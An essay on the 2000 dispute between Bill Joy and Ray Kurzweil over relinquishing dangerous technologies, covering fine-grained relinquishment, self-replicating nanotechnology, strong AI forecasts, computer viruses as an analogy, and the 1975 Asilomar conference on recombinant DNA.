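# Fine-grained relinquishment and professional guidelines as a model for governing dangerous AI

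## The dispute over self-replicating technologies and strong AI in 2000

Relinquishment means deliberately not developing something because it looks too dangerous. It can be broad, which means giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology, or fine-grained, where the people who work in a field agree to give up one narrowly defined capability and carry on with everything else. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil argued for the fine-grained kind in a magazine article, *Promise and Peril* (2000). He wanted technologists to adopt it through professional guidelines, which are rules of conduct that practitioners write for themselves.

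Kurzweil was replying to the computer scientist Bill Joy, whose *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) had called six months earlier for limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The two men agreed more than their audiences tended to assume. Both expected engineered diseases, self-replicating machines and superhuman AI to become possible within a few decades, and both thought the results could be catastrophic, but they disagreed about how much technological development to give up.

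### The people and the order of events

Joy was hard to dismiss as a technophobe. He had cofounded the computer company Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist, and had worked on the Unix operating system and the Java programming language. Casey Walker, who interviewed him after the essay came out, notes that Bill Clinton had appointed him in 1997 to co-chair a presidential advisory committee on information technology.

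Kurzweil had invented the first reading machine for the blind, but by the late 1990s he was known mainly for forecasting very rapid technical progress. He and Joy met by chance in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, after a conference where Kurzweil had debated the philosopher John Searle about whether machines could be conscious. Joy left with part of the manuscript of Kurzweil's next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and became convinced that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

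Eric Drexler had influenced both of them. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* popularised the idea of machines that build things molecule by molecule and warned of their possible dangers. That same year, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology.

The main dates are these:

- 1975: Biologists meet at Asilomar, in California, to discuss safety rules for experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms.
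- 1999: A Foresight workshop starts work on guidelines for nanotechnologists.
- April 2000: *Wired* publishes Joy's essay.
- 23 October 2000: *Interactive Week* publishes Kurzweil's reply.
- 2005: Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, restates his position at length, and denies that the strategies devised for controlling nanotechnology will work on strong AI.

### Why genetics, nanotechnology and robotics went together

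The three fields in Joy's essay were at different stages in 2000. Genetic engineering was already commercial, and US regulators had approved about fifty engineered crops. Nanotechnology in Drexler's sense existed only as designs and simulations. Joy used "robotics" to mean machines at least as intelligent as people, which nobody had built. He grouped the three as GNR because each could produce things that copy themselves, and because he thought individuals or small groups would be able to misuse them.

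Joy contrasted GNR with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale facilities. He thought knowledge alone would be enough with GNR, and wrote of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had also developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, largely for military purposes, whereas companies were developing GNR for the market and had no commercial reason to publicise the dangers.

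The contrast works better for nuclear weapons than for biology, which is on both of Joy's lists. According to Kurzweil, a routine college bioengineering laboratory had had the means to create dangerous pathogens since the 1980s, so at least one of the new dangers was not so new.

### What self-replication adds to a hazard

"A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many," Joy wrote. A bomb's size limits the harm it can do, whereas a replicator is limited by its supply of material and energy and by how fast it can spread, so a tiny release may end as badly as a large one. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying could at worst disable a machine or a network, and he feared the same process in the physical world.

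If every copy also makes copies, one device becomes 2ⁿ devices after *n* rounds of copying. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces an example of Drexler's in which a replicator takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After ten hours, or 36 rounds, there would be 2³⁶ devices, which is more than 68 billion. In less than a day, they would together weigh a ton.

Nanotechnologists called the extreme case, in which replicators turn living matter into more of themselves, "grey goo". An article in the Foresight Institute's archives uses the term "global ecophagy" instead. In 2005 Kurzweil estimated how long the process might take. He assumed 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms in the Earth's living matter and 10⁶ in each nanobot (a robot roughly the size of a blood cell or smaller), which gives 10³⁹ nanobots, or about 130 doublings. At 100 seconds per doubling, a minimum he took from the nanotechnology theorist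 Robert Freitas, this would take about three and a half hours.

Kurzweil's carbon figure looks far too high. A common modern estimate of the carbon in living things is 550 billion tonnes, or roughly 3 × 10⁴⁰ atoms. But correcting an error of more than ten-thousandfold removes only about fifteen doublings, or 25 minutes, and Kurzweil remarked that the result is not very sensitive to the inputs. Travel time matters much more, because very small machines move slowly. He thought the destruction would probably take weeks to circle the globe. He worried more about a stealthy version, in which nanobots first spread everywhere while consuming a negligible share of the carbon and then multiply in place in about ninety minutes.

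All of this assumes an autonomous replicator, a device that carries the machinery and instructions to copy itself and can sustain itself on whatever it finds in the environment. Nobody had built a non-biological one in 2000. Joy thought the breakthrough to Drexler's molecular "assemblers" was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not happen. Engineered organisms are different because bacteria and viruses already replicate.

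### Strong AI

Strong AI is Kurzweil's term for machine intelligence that matches and then exceeds human intelligence. Searle had coined the phrase in 1980 for a different idea, that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind, but Kurzweil's forecasts of machines' abilities don't depend on that. Joy wrote of robots rather than strong AI. He expected computing power to make an intelligent robot possible by about 2030, and thought it only a small step from there to a robot species that could make evolved copies of itself.

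In 2005 Kurzweil argued that the emphasis on robots was misplaced, because a sufficiently intelligent system would find its own means of acting on the world. Unlike grey goo, he wrote, strong AIs would improve their own designs as well as multiply, with each round producing a more capable system in less time than the one before. He did not expect this to happen overnight. He argued that a hundred people from a shopping mall would not get far with improving human intelligence even if they were given the templates, but that machines equal to a hundred or a thousand trained engineers might. He predicted that machines would first pass for human in conversation around 2029 and that intelligence would expand enormously in the mid-2040s.

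Joy also worried about robots for reasons other than self-replication. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had written that species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. He also quoted, with evident discomfort, a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, in which people gradually become so dependent on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Neither scenario requires a machine that replicates in the wild, so a ban on self-replication would not address a good part of the robotics problem.

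### Joy's argument for giving things up

Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. He began with two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy then considered escape into space, but objected that most people would stay behind and that the problems might well follow those who left. Drexler had proposed defending the biosphere with a nanotechnological immune system, and Joy replied that nothing could stop such a shield from attacking the biosphere itself. He thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would have side effects at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He concluded that the only remaining option was to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit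 of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's claim that defences would fail or backfire is the weakest step in his argument. His conclusion depends on ruling defences out, but he gave little support for the claim.

Joy cited the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons as a precedent. The country had reasoned that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but could then be copied easily and reach rogue states or terrorists. The conventions of 1972 and 1993 later extended the renunciation of biological and chemical weapons to other countries. Joy called this a "shining example", which is too generous, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and kept a large secret programme going. Kurzweil mentions that Soviet weapons scientists were engineering pathogens. Joy's best case of relinquishment was also already fairly narrow, since the United States gave up a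 class of weapons while the rest of microbiology carried on.

### Verification and a code of conduct

Joy knew that a promise to abstain would be worth little if nobody could check it. As a rule of thumb, he proposed that verification gets harder in proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden activities from legitimate ones. Nuclear technology had been comparatively easy to verify because its civilian and military uses were reasonably separable, bomb tests were conspicuous, and instruments could detect radioactivity. The civilian and military uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) could not be separated as easily.

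Verifying relinquishment would require inspections of private companies, cyberspace and physical sites on an unprecedented scale. Joy expected strong resistance from people who valued their privacy and from firms with secrets to protect, and he suggested new forms of intellectual property protection to make the openness easier to accept. He took the arrangements for biological weapons as his model, which was a poor choice because the 1972 convention has no inspectorate.

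Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of ethical conduct, resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle when necessary, "even at high personal cost". He was following Hans Bethe, a senior physicist of the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. Joy proposed the code as an aid to verification, presumably because insiders can report what inspectors would miss. Kurzweil held a similar view, as he also wanted professional ethics and outside oversight.

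### The replies, and the question of granularity

Kurzweil cites a *New York Times* report that about ten thousand articles discussed Joy's essay. Some critics thought Joy had overlooked society's influence on technology, including John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They recalled that futurists of the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties then slowed the industry to a crawl. Consumer boycotts were having a similar effect on genetically modified food as they wrote.

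They also accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", that is, of treating every step after the first as trivial. This criticism has held up well on nanotechnology, where they saw no detailed route from simulation to working systems, and self-replicating assemblers have still not been built. It has held up badly on AI, since they thought computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's linguistic competence.

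Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, debated Kurzweil in an exchange of letters published as *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. He argued that people are so bad at judging where technologies are headed that they should not give one up because of reasoned forecasts alone, and that nobody could yet say whether machine intelligence would be achieved. He still accepted Kurzweil's proposed remedies, including ethical guidelines, as partial ones.

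Kurzweil took Joy's forecasts seriously and often defended them in public, but he objected to Joy's remedy, which he described as a halt to research "in broad fields such as nanotechnology". Joy's own wording was vaguer. He wrote of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies" without listing them, and he thought people might work out what to give up once they had agreed on where they wanted to go. Readers still had some reason to think he meant whole fields. He had said that these technologies were too powerful to defend against, and he ended by attacking perpetual economic growth, which suggested that he wanted more than a narrow ban.

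Joy himself seems to have been unsure. In Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), he said he had written a book of prescriptions but was holding it back because they did not satisfy him. He later told Kurzweil by email that he had never intended broad relinquishment, and suggested a prohibition on self-replicating nanotechnology, much like the Foresight Institute's guideline. By then he was a venture capitalist investing in nanotechnology for renewable energy. In October 2005, he and Kurzweil argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, according to *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*.

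In his first reply, Kurzweil wrote that if he and Joy differed, it was over "the granularity of relinquishment that is both feasible and desirable". Granularity here means how much people give up, which might be all modern technology (Kaczynski's position), a field, or one capability within a field. Giving up less is more desirable in that it sacrifices fewer benefits, but it may be less feasible. By Joy's rule of thumb, it may be harder to verify, because the forbidden work could look much like the permitted work.

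## What fine-grained relinquishment means and the argument for it

Kurzweil never formally defined fine-grained relinquishment, but his examples make the idea fairly clear. In *Promise and Peril*, he endorsed a Foresight Institute guideline under which nanotechnologists would agree not to develop physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. They could still pursue the rest of nanotechnology, including replicators that work only under artificial conditions. His other example was a ban on replicators that carry their own copying instructions. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had proposed an alternative, the broadcast architecture, in which a replicator must receive its instructions from a central source and so cannot copy itself on its own.

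In both examples, people who work in the field give up, as a matter of professional ethics, a capability that a device could have, and they set no date for taking it up again. Kurzweil did not expect this to be enough. He also wanted regulatory oversight, defences tailored to each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

### How much to give up

Kaczynski wanted people to renounce all modern technology, which Kurzweil thought neither desirable nor feasible. The environmentalist Bill McKibben took the milder view that people should keep the technology they had but develop no more. He compared technology to beer, saying that one or two may be good but eight are a mistake. Kurzweil objected that this ignored the sick and poor people whom further progress could help.

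A less sweeping option was to give up one field, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil rejected this too, because he saw nanotechnology as the result of miniaturisation across a great many unrelated projects. He told a congressional hearing, published as the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), that people could not relinquish nanotechnology "without essentially relinquishing all of technology". If so, giving up a field amounts to Kaczynski's position, which leaves only narrow capabilities as candidates for relinquishment.

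This argument is incomplete because "nanotechnology" had two meanings. In his testimony, Kurzweil used the broad one, which covers anything with key features smaller than about 100 nanometres, including ordinary computer chips. Joy was worried about Drexler's molecular assemblers. The chemist Vicki Colvin told the same hearing that none of the technical challenges set by the US government's nanotechnology programme involved self-replicating machines. People could apparently have given up the whole study of assemblers and kept most of what everyone else called nanotechnology. Kurzweil did not discuss such options between giving up a whole field and giving up a single capability.

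### Moratoriums and safety regulation

A moratorium is a temporary halt to specified work, usually while people assess its risks. In one of Kurzweil's examples, transplant surgeons had suspended the transplanting of certain animal organs into people for fear of spreading dormant viruses. A moratorium can also be very broad. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) reports that the campaign group ETC called for one on all nanotechnology research. Most of Kurzweil's objections to broad relinquishment also apply to that proposal, even though the halt would have been temporary. He accepted that targeted moratoriums might sometimes be necessary, but thought nanotechnology was unlikely to need one.

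Relinquishment is harder to distinguish from ordinary safety regulation, and Kurzweil blurred the two in 2005 when he described safety regulations as "essentially fine-grained relinquishment". He was partly right, since a rule against selling untested drugs does remove one narrow option. But regulators mostly set conditions on what people may do, and the state punishes those who violate them. The Foresight guideline would rule out any replicator that could survive in the wild, however thoroughly tested, and practitioners would impose the rule on themselves.

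Kurzweil's argument makes more sense if fine-grained relinquishment means a standing refusal to build some particular thing. If it includes every safety rule, almost nobody opposes it, and Kurzweil and Joy have little left to disagree about. That broad definition is also awkward for Kurzweil because he went straight on to complain that American drug regulators were too slow.

### Benefits and competition

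Kurzweil's case against giving up whole fields begins by pointing out that people would lose the benefits. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the same techniques. He is surely right that people would lose out, though he sometimes exaggerated how much. In 2005 he wrote that each year's delay in treatments for heart disease led to a million American deaths. Heart disease was killing about 650,000 Americans a year at the time, so even a perfect cure could not have saved that many.

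Large benefits alone do not justify pursuing a field that could kill everyone. Suppose that giving up the field means losing benefits worth *B*, that a catastrophe would do harm *D*, and that giving up the field lowers the probability of catastrophe by *p*. On simple expected-value reasoning, people should give it up if *p* × *D* is greater than *B*. Kurzweil agreed that extinction was possible, so he could not argue that *D* was small. He had to argue that *p* was close to zero or negative. His case therefore depends mostly on his claims that broad bans would fail and would make matters worse.

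Kurzweil expected broad bans to fail partly because of competition. Relinquishing technological advancement, he wrote, would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". This is a reasonable worry for a country acting alone, although "suicide" is too strong. Italy and Germany have both closed all their nuclear power stations and are still rich. Neither country ended nuclear power elsewhere, which supports Kurzweil's stronger point, that one country's ban doesn't stop a technology. But if everyone stopped together, nobody would fall behind, so the argument from competition shows only that a broad ban needs international agreement.

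Max More, a philosopher at the transhumanist Extropy Institute, argued that no such agreement would hold. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he wrote that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. The record is more mixed than that, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them.

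Competition can also defeat a narrow ban if the banned capability is very valuable. Kurzweil told Congress that self-replication was the most cost-effective way to make nanobots by the billion, and in 2005 he expected it to have extensive military uses. Nanotechnologists could give up wild replicators only because they seemed to have a substitute in the broadcast architecture, which would allow mass production under central control. Kurzweil left this condition implicit, but More stated it when he saw a place for voluntary, fine-grained relinquishment "where safer technological paths are available". Without a safer path, a firm that gives up a profitable capability faces the same pressure that Kurzweil described for whole fields.

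### Driving the work underground

Kurzweil also argued that the work would continue under a broad ban, but terrorists and other irresponsible people would end up with "a monopoly on deadly expertise". In 2005 he added that responsible researchers would lose access to the tools needed to build defences. In an extract from another article, which the Foresight Institute posted as *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*, he described developing standards and defences as a race and broad relinquishment as a distraction from it.

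The secret Soviet germ-weapons programme provides some evidence for this. Hughes notes that several other signatories of the 1972 convention also cheated, and thinks America's strong biomedical sector later left it able to respond anyway. This fits Kurzweil's account, but the main violator was a superpower, not a terrorist group, and the ban was narrow. Because microbiology stayed legal everywhere, the Soviet Union could hide its weapons work behind lawful research, while other countries kept the means to defend themselves.

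Two of Kurzweil's claims are in tension. He argued that nobody can halt nanotechnology because it consists of a myriad of separate projects, but his argument that a ban would be dangerous supposed that a hidden few could carry on without the rest. A clandestine group should progress much more slowly than an open field because it has little open literature to draw on and cannot recruit freely. However, it could still borrow from neighbouring fields that remained legal, and a government could hide a large programme. It is not obvious whether slow progress in bad hands is more dangerous than fast progress in mostly good hands, and Kurzweil offered no estimate.

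He thought that only a worldwide totalitarian system could enforce a broad ban. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later reached a related conclusion about inventions that could devastate civilisation. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) quotes him as writing that a general capacity to deal with them would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

The need for surveillance depends more on how small the dangerous group can be than on how broad the ban is. One person secretly building a wild replicator is as hard to find under a narrow ban as under a broad one, and probably harder, since other laboratories may be doing similar work legally. Kurzweil thought his own approach would also require surveillance. He expected that by the 2020s governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor software running in people's bodies and brains.

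### Cutting one capability out of an entangled technology

Even if broad bans are hopeless, narrow ones may be impossible too. Kurzweil weakened his own case for narrow bans by quoting, with approval, Kaczynski's claim that modern technology is a unified system, so nobody can remove the bad parts and keep the good. Kurzweil rejected Kaczynski's verdict on technology as a whole but agreed that its benefits and risks are deeply entangled.

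Kurzweil did not directly explain how people could give up one part of technology when the parts depend on each other, but there is a fairly good answer on his behalf, which is that some parts have little else depending on them. Kaczynski's example was medicine, which relies on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science and would suffer if people gave up any of them. Hardly anything relies in this way on a machine that can gather resources and copy itself in the open. Interdependence is then a reason to prefer narrow relinquishment, because people lose more by giving up the things on which a lot else depends.

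Fine-grained relinquishment works better for devices than for knowledge. Someone who can build a safe replicator knows most of what it takes to build an unsafe one. Kurzweil described how an attacker could alter a broadcast-architecture device so that it kept its replication codes and passed them on to its copies. Designers could give the device too little memory to hold the full code, but the attacker could add more. People who practise fine-grained relinquishment may therefore still need little extra work to build what they have given up.

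People also have to establish, case by case, how far they can leave out a dangerous capability without losing the useful ones. Kurzweil proposed no test for this separability, and success with replicators would be weak evidence about other capabilities.

### Whether the 99.99 percent argument defeats narrow bans

The Foresight Institute argued in its *Foresight Guidelines* that a completely effective ban could in theory avoid the risks of nanotechnology, but a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave development to the 0.01 percent who evaded it. The institute was discussing treaties that would cover nanotechnology in general, but the same reasoning applies to narrower bans.

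If *n* groups can build a wild replicator, and each has the same small, independent probability *q* of ignoring a ban on it, the chance that at least one ignores the ban is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is 0.01 percent, the chance is about 1 percent for 100 groups and 63 percent for 10,000. One group may be enough to make the ban fail, since the replicator copies itself. As a technology spreads and *n* rises, any ban, broad or narrow, becomes likely to fail.

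Under a narrow ban, people can get most of the benefits legally, so they have less reason to cheat, which should lower *q*. If somebody cheats anyway, experts still working in the field might notice and respond. But the cheating is harder to spot among similar legal work. Keeping those experts is probably the most important of these effects, and if so, the value of a narrow ban depends on the defences that go with it.

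The institute expected enforcement of any future version of its rules to be "inherently imperfect", and it warned that overly restrictive revisions could drive research underground. Kurzweil thought the guidelines were likely to prevent accidental releases, but that a sufficiently determined opponent might be able to defeat every layer of protection. This modest claim is defensible, since professional rules can keep careful people from having accidents, which matters a good deal when a single accident could be catastrophic.

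### Kurzweil's two exceptions

Kurzweil called a prohibition on self-replicating nanotechnology reasonable overall, but in 2005 he wanted two exceptions. One was for self-replicating probes that would explore other planetary systems. This exception weakens the rule only slightly, because the rule's main purpose is to protect life on Earth. But engineers would first have to develop a machine that could sustain and copy itself using whatever it found, and they would presumably do that on or near Earth.

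The other exception was for a planetary immune system of nanobots spread throughout the natural environment, which would destroy rogue replicators. Robert Freitas thought these defenders would not need to copy themselves, because non-replicating factories placed around the world in advance could make large numbers of them when a threat appeared. Kurzweil agreed that this would be enough in the early stages, but he expected that once strong AI merged with nanotechnology, the defenders would have to replicate quickly on the spot.

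Such a defender would be the kind of device the guideline rules out, and it would have to outperform the machines it was fighting. Anyone developing wild replicators could also claim to be working on defence. The institute had already written that restrictions on misuse should not hold back defensive measures by "responsible members of the international community", but it had not settled who those members were.

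Similarly, in 2001 the Bush administration rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect the secrecy of American biodefence research. The United States remained a party to the convention, although Hughes describes the rejection as a withdrawal.

The exception also makes the relinquishment temporary, since people would give up wild replicators only until they decided they needed some. Kurzweil had changed his position quickly. In April 2003 he assured the House Committee on Science that releasing non-biological replicators into the natural environment was "nobody's proposal".

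Joy had objected that such a shield might attack the biosphere. Kurzweil replied that nobody would choose to live without an immune system because autoimmune diseases exist. The comparison understates the danger, because an autoimmune disease harms one person at a time, while the shield could harm the only biosphere we have. Freitas's design would not require an exception to the rule, so making one does not seem worth the risk unless his design proved inadequate.

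### The analogy with computer viruses

Kurzweil's main evidence that defences can keep up was the computer virus, another artificial thing that copies itself. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but defenders had largely contained them. In 2000 he put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit from computers and communication links. He gave no source for the figure, and in 2003 and 2005 he wrote only of "a small fraction". He stressed that defenders had contained viruses in an almost unregulated industry.

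Kurzweil thought his case was stronger because computer viruses rarely kill anyone. For that reason, people release them more readily and defend against them less urgently. He expected a far more intense response to replicators that could kill on a large scale.

Langdon Winner, a political theorist who testified alongside Kurzweil in 2003, objected that computer viruses exist within certain kinds of systems, whereas the products of nanotechnology would enter human bodies and the biosphere. Winner favoured technologies whose consequences people can reverse. Kurzweil replied that nobody proposed to release replicators, but this did not address accidents or attacks.

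Winner's objection seems right. An administrator can wipe an infected computer and restore it from a backup. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that people cannot rely on trial and error with threats to human survival, yet by his own account defences against computer viruses developed incrementally, in response to each new challenge.

He also believed that restricting knowledge about software viruses would have slowed defenders. But in the same year, he opposed publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Both positions can be right only if openness helps defenders more with software than with pathogens, which would be another limit on the analogy.

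Even for software, the record looks less comforting than it did in 2005. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed the patch, including some in British hospitals. In June another attack, NotPetya, spread partly through the same flaw and did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

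Kurzweil could fairly reply that $10 billion is a tiny share of what the world gains from computers. Networks still work, and few people would give them up. But he told Congress in 2003 that defensive software had stayed a step ahead. In 2017 that lead was not enough, because a patch protects only the machines that have installed it.

AI tools that find flaws quickly could make such delays more harmful. An attacker can use a new flaw immediately, whereas defenders have to write a fix and persuade everyone to install it. Software users can often survive a late fix, but a late defence might be useless against a replicator that spreads through the biosphere in weeks.

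### More's support and the case for giving up more

Max More published his essay in May 2000, five months before Kurzweil's article, and already credited Kurzweil with the idea of fine-grained relinquishment. He thought it could reduce the risk of accidents "among those willing to play this game", but he expected less cautious or less benevolent developers to refuse even fine-grained limits. He regarded unilateral relinquishment as unilateral disarmament, and he wanted open societies to speed up their research to stay ahead of those developers.

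More's disagreement with Joy was partly about values. More wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, that would not make it the most ethical choice for people who value the unfettered search for knowledge. Few readers will agree, and Kurzweil's argument does not depend on this view.

Joy argued that if the unlimited pursuit of knowledge puts everyone in danger of extinction, people should reconsider even their commitment to open access. That does not answer the charge that bans fail. A stronger argument for broad relinquishment concerns *n*, the number of groups able to build the dangerous technology. Under a narrow ban, the field keeps advancing, and each improvement in tools and training makes the last step feasible for more groups. A halt to the whole field keeps *n* down even if some groups violate it, because a violator must do alone the work that thousands of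 researchers would otherwise have done first. Inspectors also have an easier job when all work in the field is illegal.

Kurzweil would answer that a halt stops the defenders too. Which side is right depends on whether progress in a field helps attackers or defenders more. He could point to the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease, when researchers sequenced the virus within 31 days and soon had a test for it. Defenders look much worse off against replicators. In his own scenario of a stealthy attack, the final phase takes about ninety minutes, so defences would have to be in place everywhere beforehand. Yet in 2005 he thought it premature to develop specific ones. On those assumptions, keeping people well away from the capability looks safer than racing to defend against it, if governments could agree to do so.

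Hughes thought technology bans "cannot and will not be implemented", but he also considered voluntary self-regulation inadequate. He welcomed professional codes as a first step that could allow time for international agencies with the power to inspect laboratories and punish violators, by military force if necessary. He conceded that this proposal might sound as unrealistic as abolishing the technologies.

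## What biologists gave up at Asilomar in 1975, and whether it worked

Kurzweil's main historical evidence that technologists can govern a dangerous field themselves came from biology. In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. Kurzweil said the moratorium lasted ten months and that biologists strictly complied, which is roughly right. But they gave up almost nothing permanently, so Asilomar is a better precedent for containment (keeping a dangerous thing from spreading) than for relinquishment.

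### Paul Berg's halted experiment

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry foreign genes into animal cells and study how those genes worked. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40's genes into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan on a summer course in June 1971, one of her teachers, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. He feared that bacteria carrying cancer genes would escape and colonise people.

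Berg was annoyed, but he consulted other scientists and found that he could not rule out the danger. He halted the experiment in December 1971, according to the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025). Mertz was disappointed, though she later said even a one-in-10³⁰ chance of danger was more than she wanted to be responsible for.

This sacrifice was very narrow. Berg's laboratory still joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube, and left out only the step of putting the result into living bacteria. Berg spoke only of postponing that step.

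Some evidence already suggested that the danger was small. Several million people had received polio vaccine from early batches contaminated with SV40. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that the data available by January 1973 suggested no change in their cancer rates, although a fuller search was needed to be sure.

### The letters of 1973 and 1974

Berg's method was so laborious that hardly anyone else could have used it. That changed in 1972, when Mertz and a colleague found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky ends" when it cuts DNA. Any two pieces cut with it will join, whatever organisms they came from. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen soon used the enzyme to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Berg later said a high-school student could have done such experiments.

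Boyer described the work in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, an informal scientific meeting, and another participant remarked that they could now put together any DNA they wanted. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, after half an hour's discussion, those still present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The letter warned that the new hybrids might have "biological activity of unpredictable nature". It also warned that they "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public", as quoted in Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. Singer and Söll asked for a committee to recommend actions or guidelines, and *Science* published the letter that September.

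The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee. His group met for one day, on 17 April 1974, and announced its conclusions on 18 July. It asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

- Type I: making new self-copying plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to form toxins, where those strains did not already have it.
- Type II: linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

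The group asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" experiments that linked animal DNA to plasmids or to phages (viruses that infect bacteria). Its members had disagreed about these experiments because the category was so broad and the risks varied so much, according to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010). The group also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

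*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that the list was short partly because its drafters wanted other scientists to accept it. This supports Kurzweil's view that people will agree to narrow limits more readily than to broad ones. Berg told Grace that the drafters believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody was willing to put the risk at zero. They asked for a delay of some months while people found out more, which is much easier to grant than a permanent ban.

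### Four days of argument

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. According to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 155 people took part: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. Berg drew up the final guest list himself. Three working groups reported on plasmids, on animal viruses, and on DNA from organisms whose cells have nuclei, such as animals and plants.

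The scientists disagreed about how much caution was necessary. The plasmid group proposed six classes of experiment and wanted nobody to perform those in the sixth for the time being. The virus group thought most of the work could go ahead under existing rules for tumour viruses, but one member, Andrew Lewis, wanted to wait for safer ways of carrying the DNA. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now called for an end to the pause without the detailed restrictions the plasmid group wanted.

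Berg later recalled that the debate changed when somebody suggested grading experiments by risk and setting stricter rules for the riskier ones. People who thought the whole field was dangerous could then argue about particular experiments with people who thought all of it was safe. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, proposed breeding bacteria, plasmids and phages that could not survive outside the laboratory.

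On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research injured somebody. By most accounts this frightened the audience into wanting an agreement. The organisers spent that night writing a draft. They had decided against a vote because they expected to lose, but Brenner pressed for a show of hands on the last morning, and the draft passed with only four or five people opposed, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen. He later said that people with contrary views had been afraid to voice them, so the vote may overstate how far the participants agreed.

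### Matching containment to risk

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the result. Scientists were to make containment part of the design of every experiment, and its effectiveness was to match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The scheme had four levels:

| Risk | When it applies | Physical containment | Bacteria and carriers of DNA |
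|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be minimal | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | The experiment makes a new kind of organism, but the evidence suggests it will not be appreciably more harmful or harder to treat | As above, plus no pipetting by mouth, restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that throws up droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
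| Moderate | The organism may have a significant potential to cause disease or disrupt the environment | As above, plus gloves, filtered vacuum lines and lower air pressure inside than outside | Only ones with an appreciably impaired ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers, changes of clothing, and treatment of exhaust air and waste | Only rigorously tested ones whose growth scientists can confine to the laboratory |

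The last column is biological containment, which Berg and colleagues considered the most significant protection. The host bacterium had to need such specific conditions that it couldn't survive in a natural environment, and the vector (the plasmid or phage that carries the foreign DNA) had to be unable to spread to other hosts.

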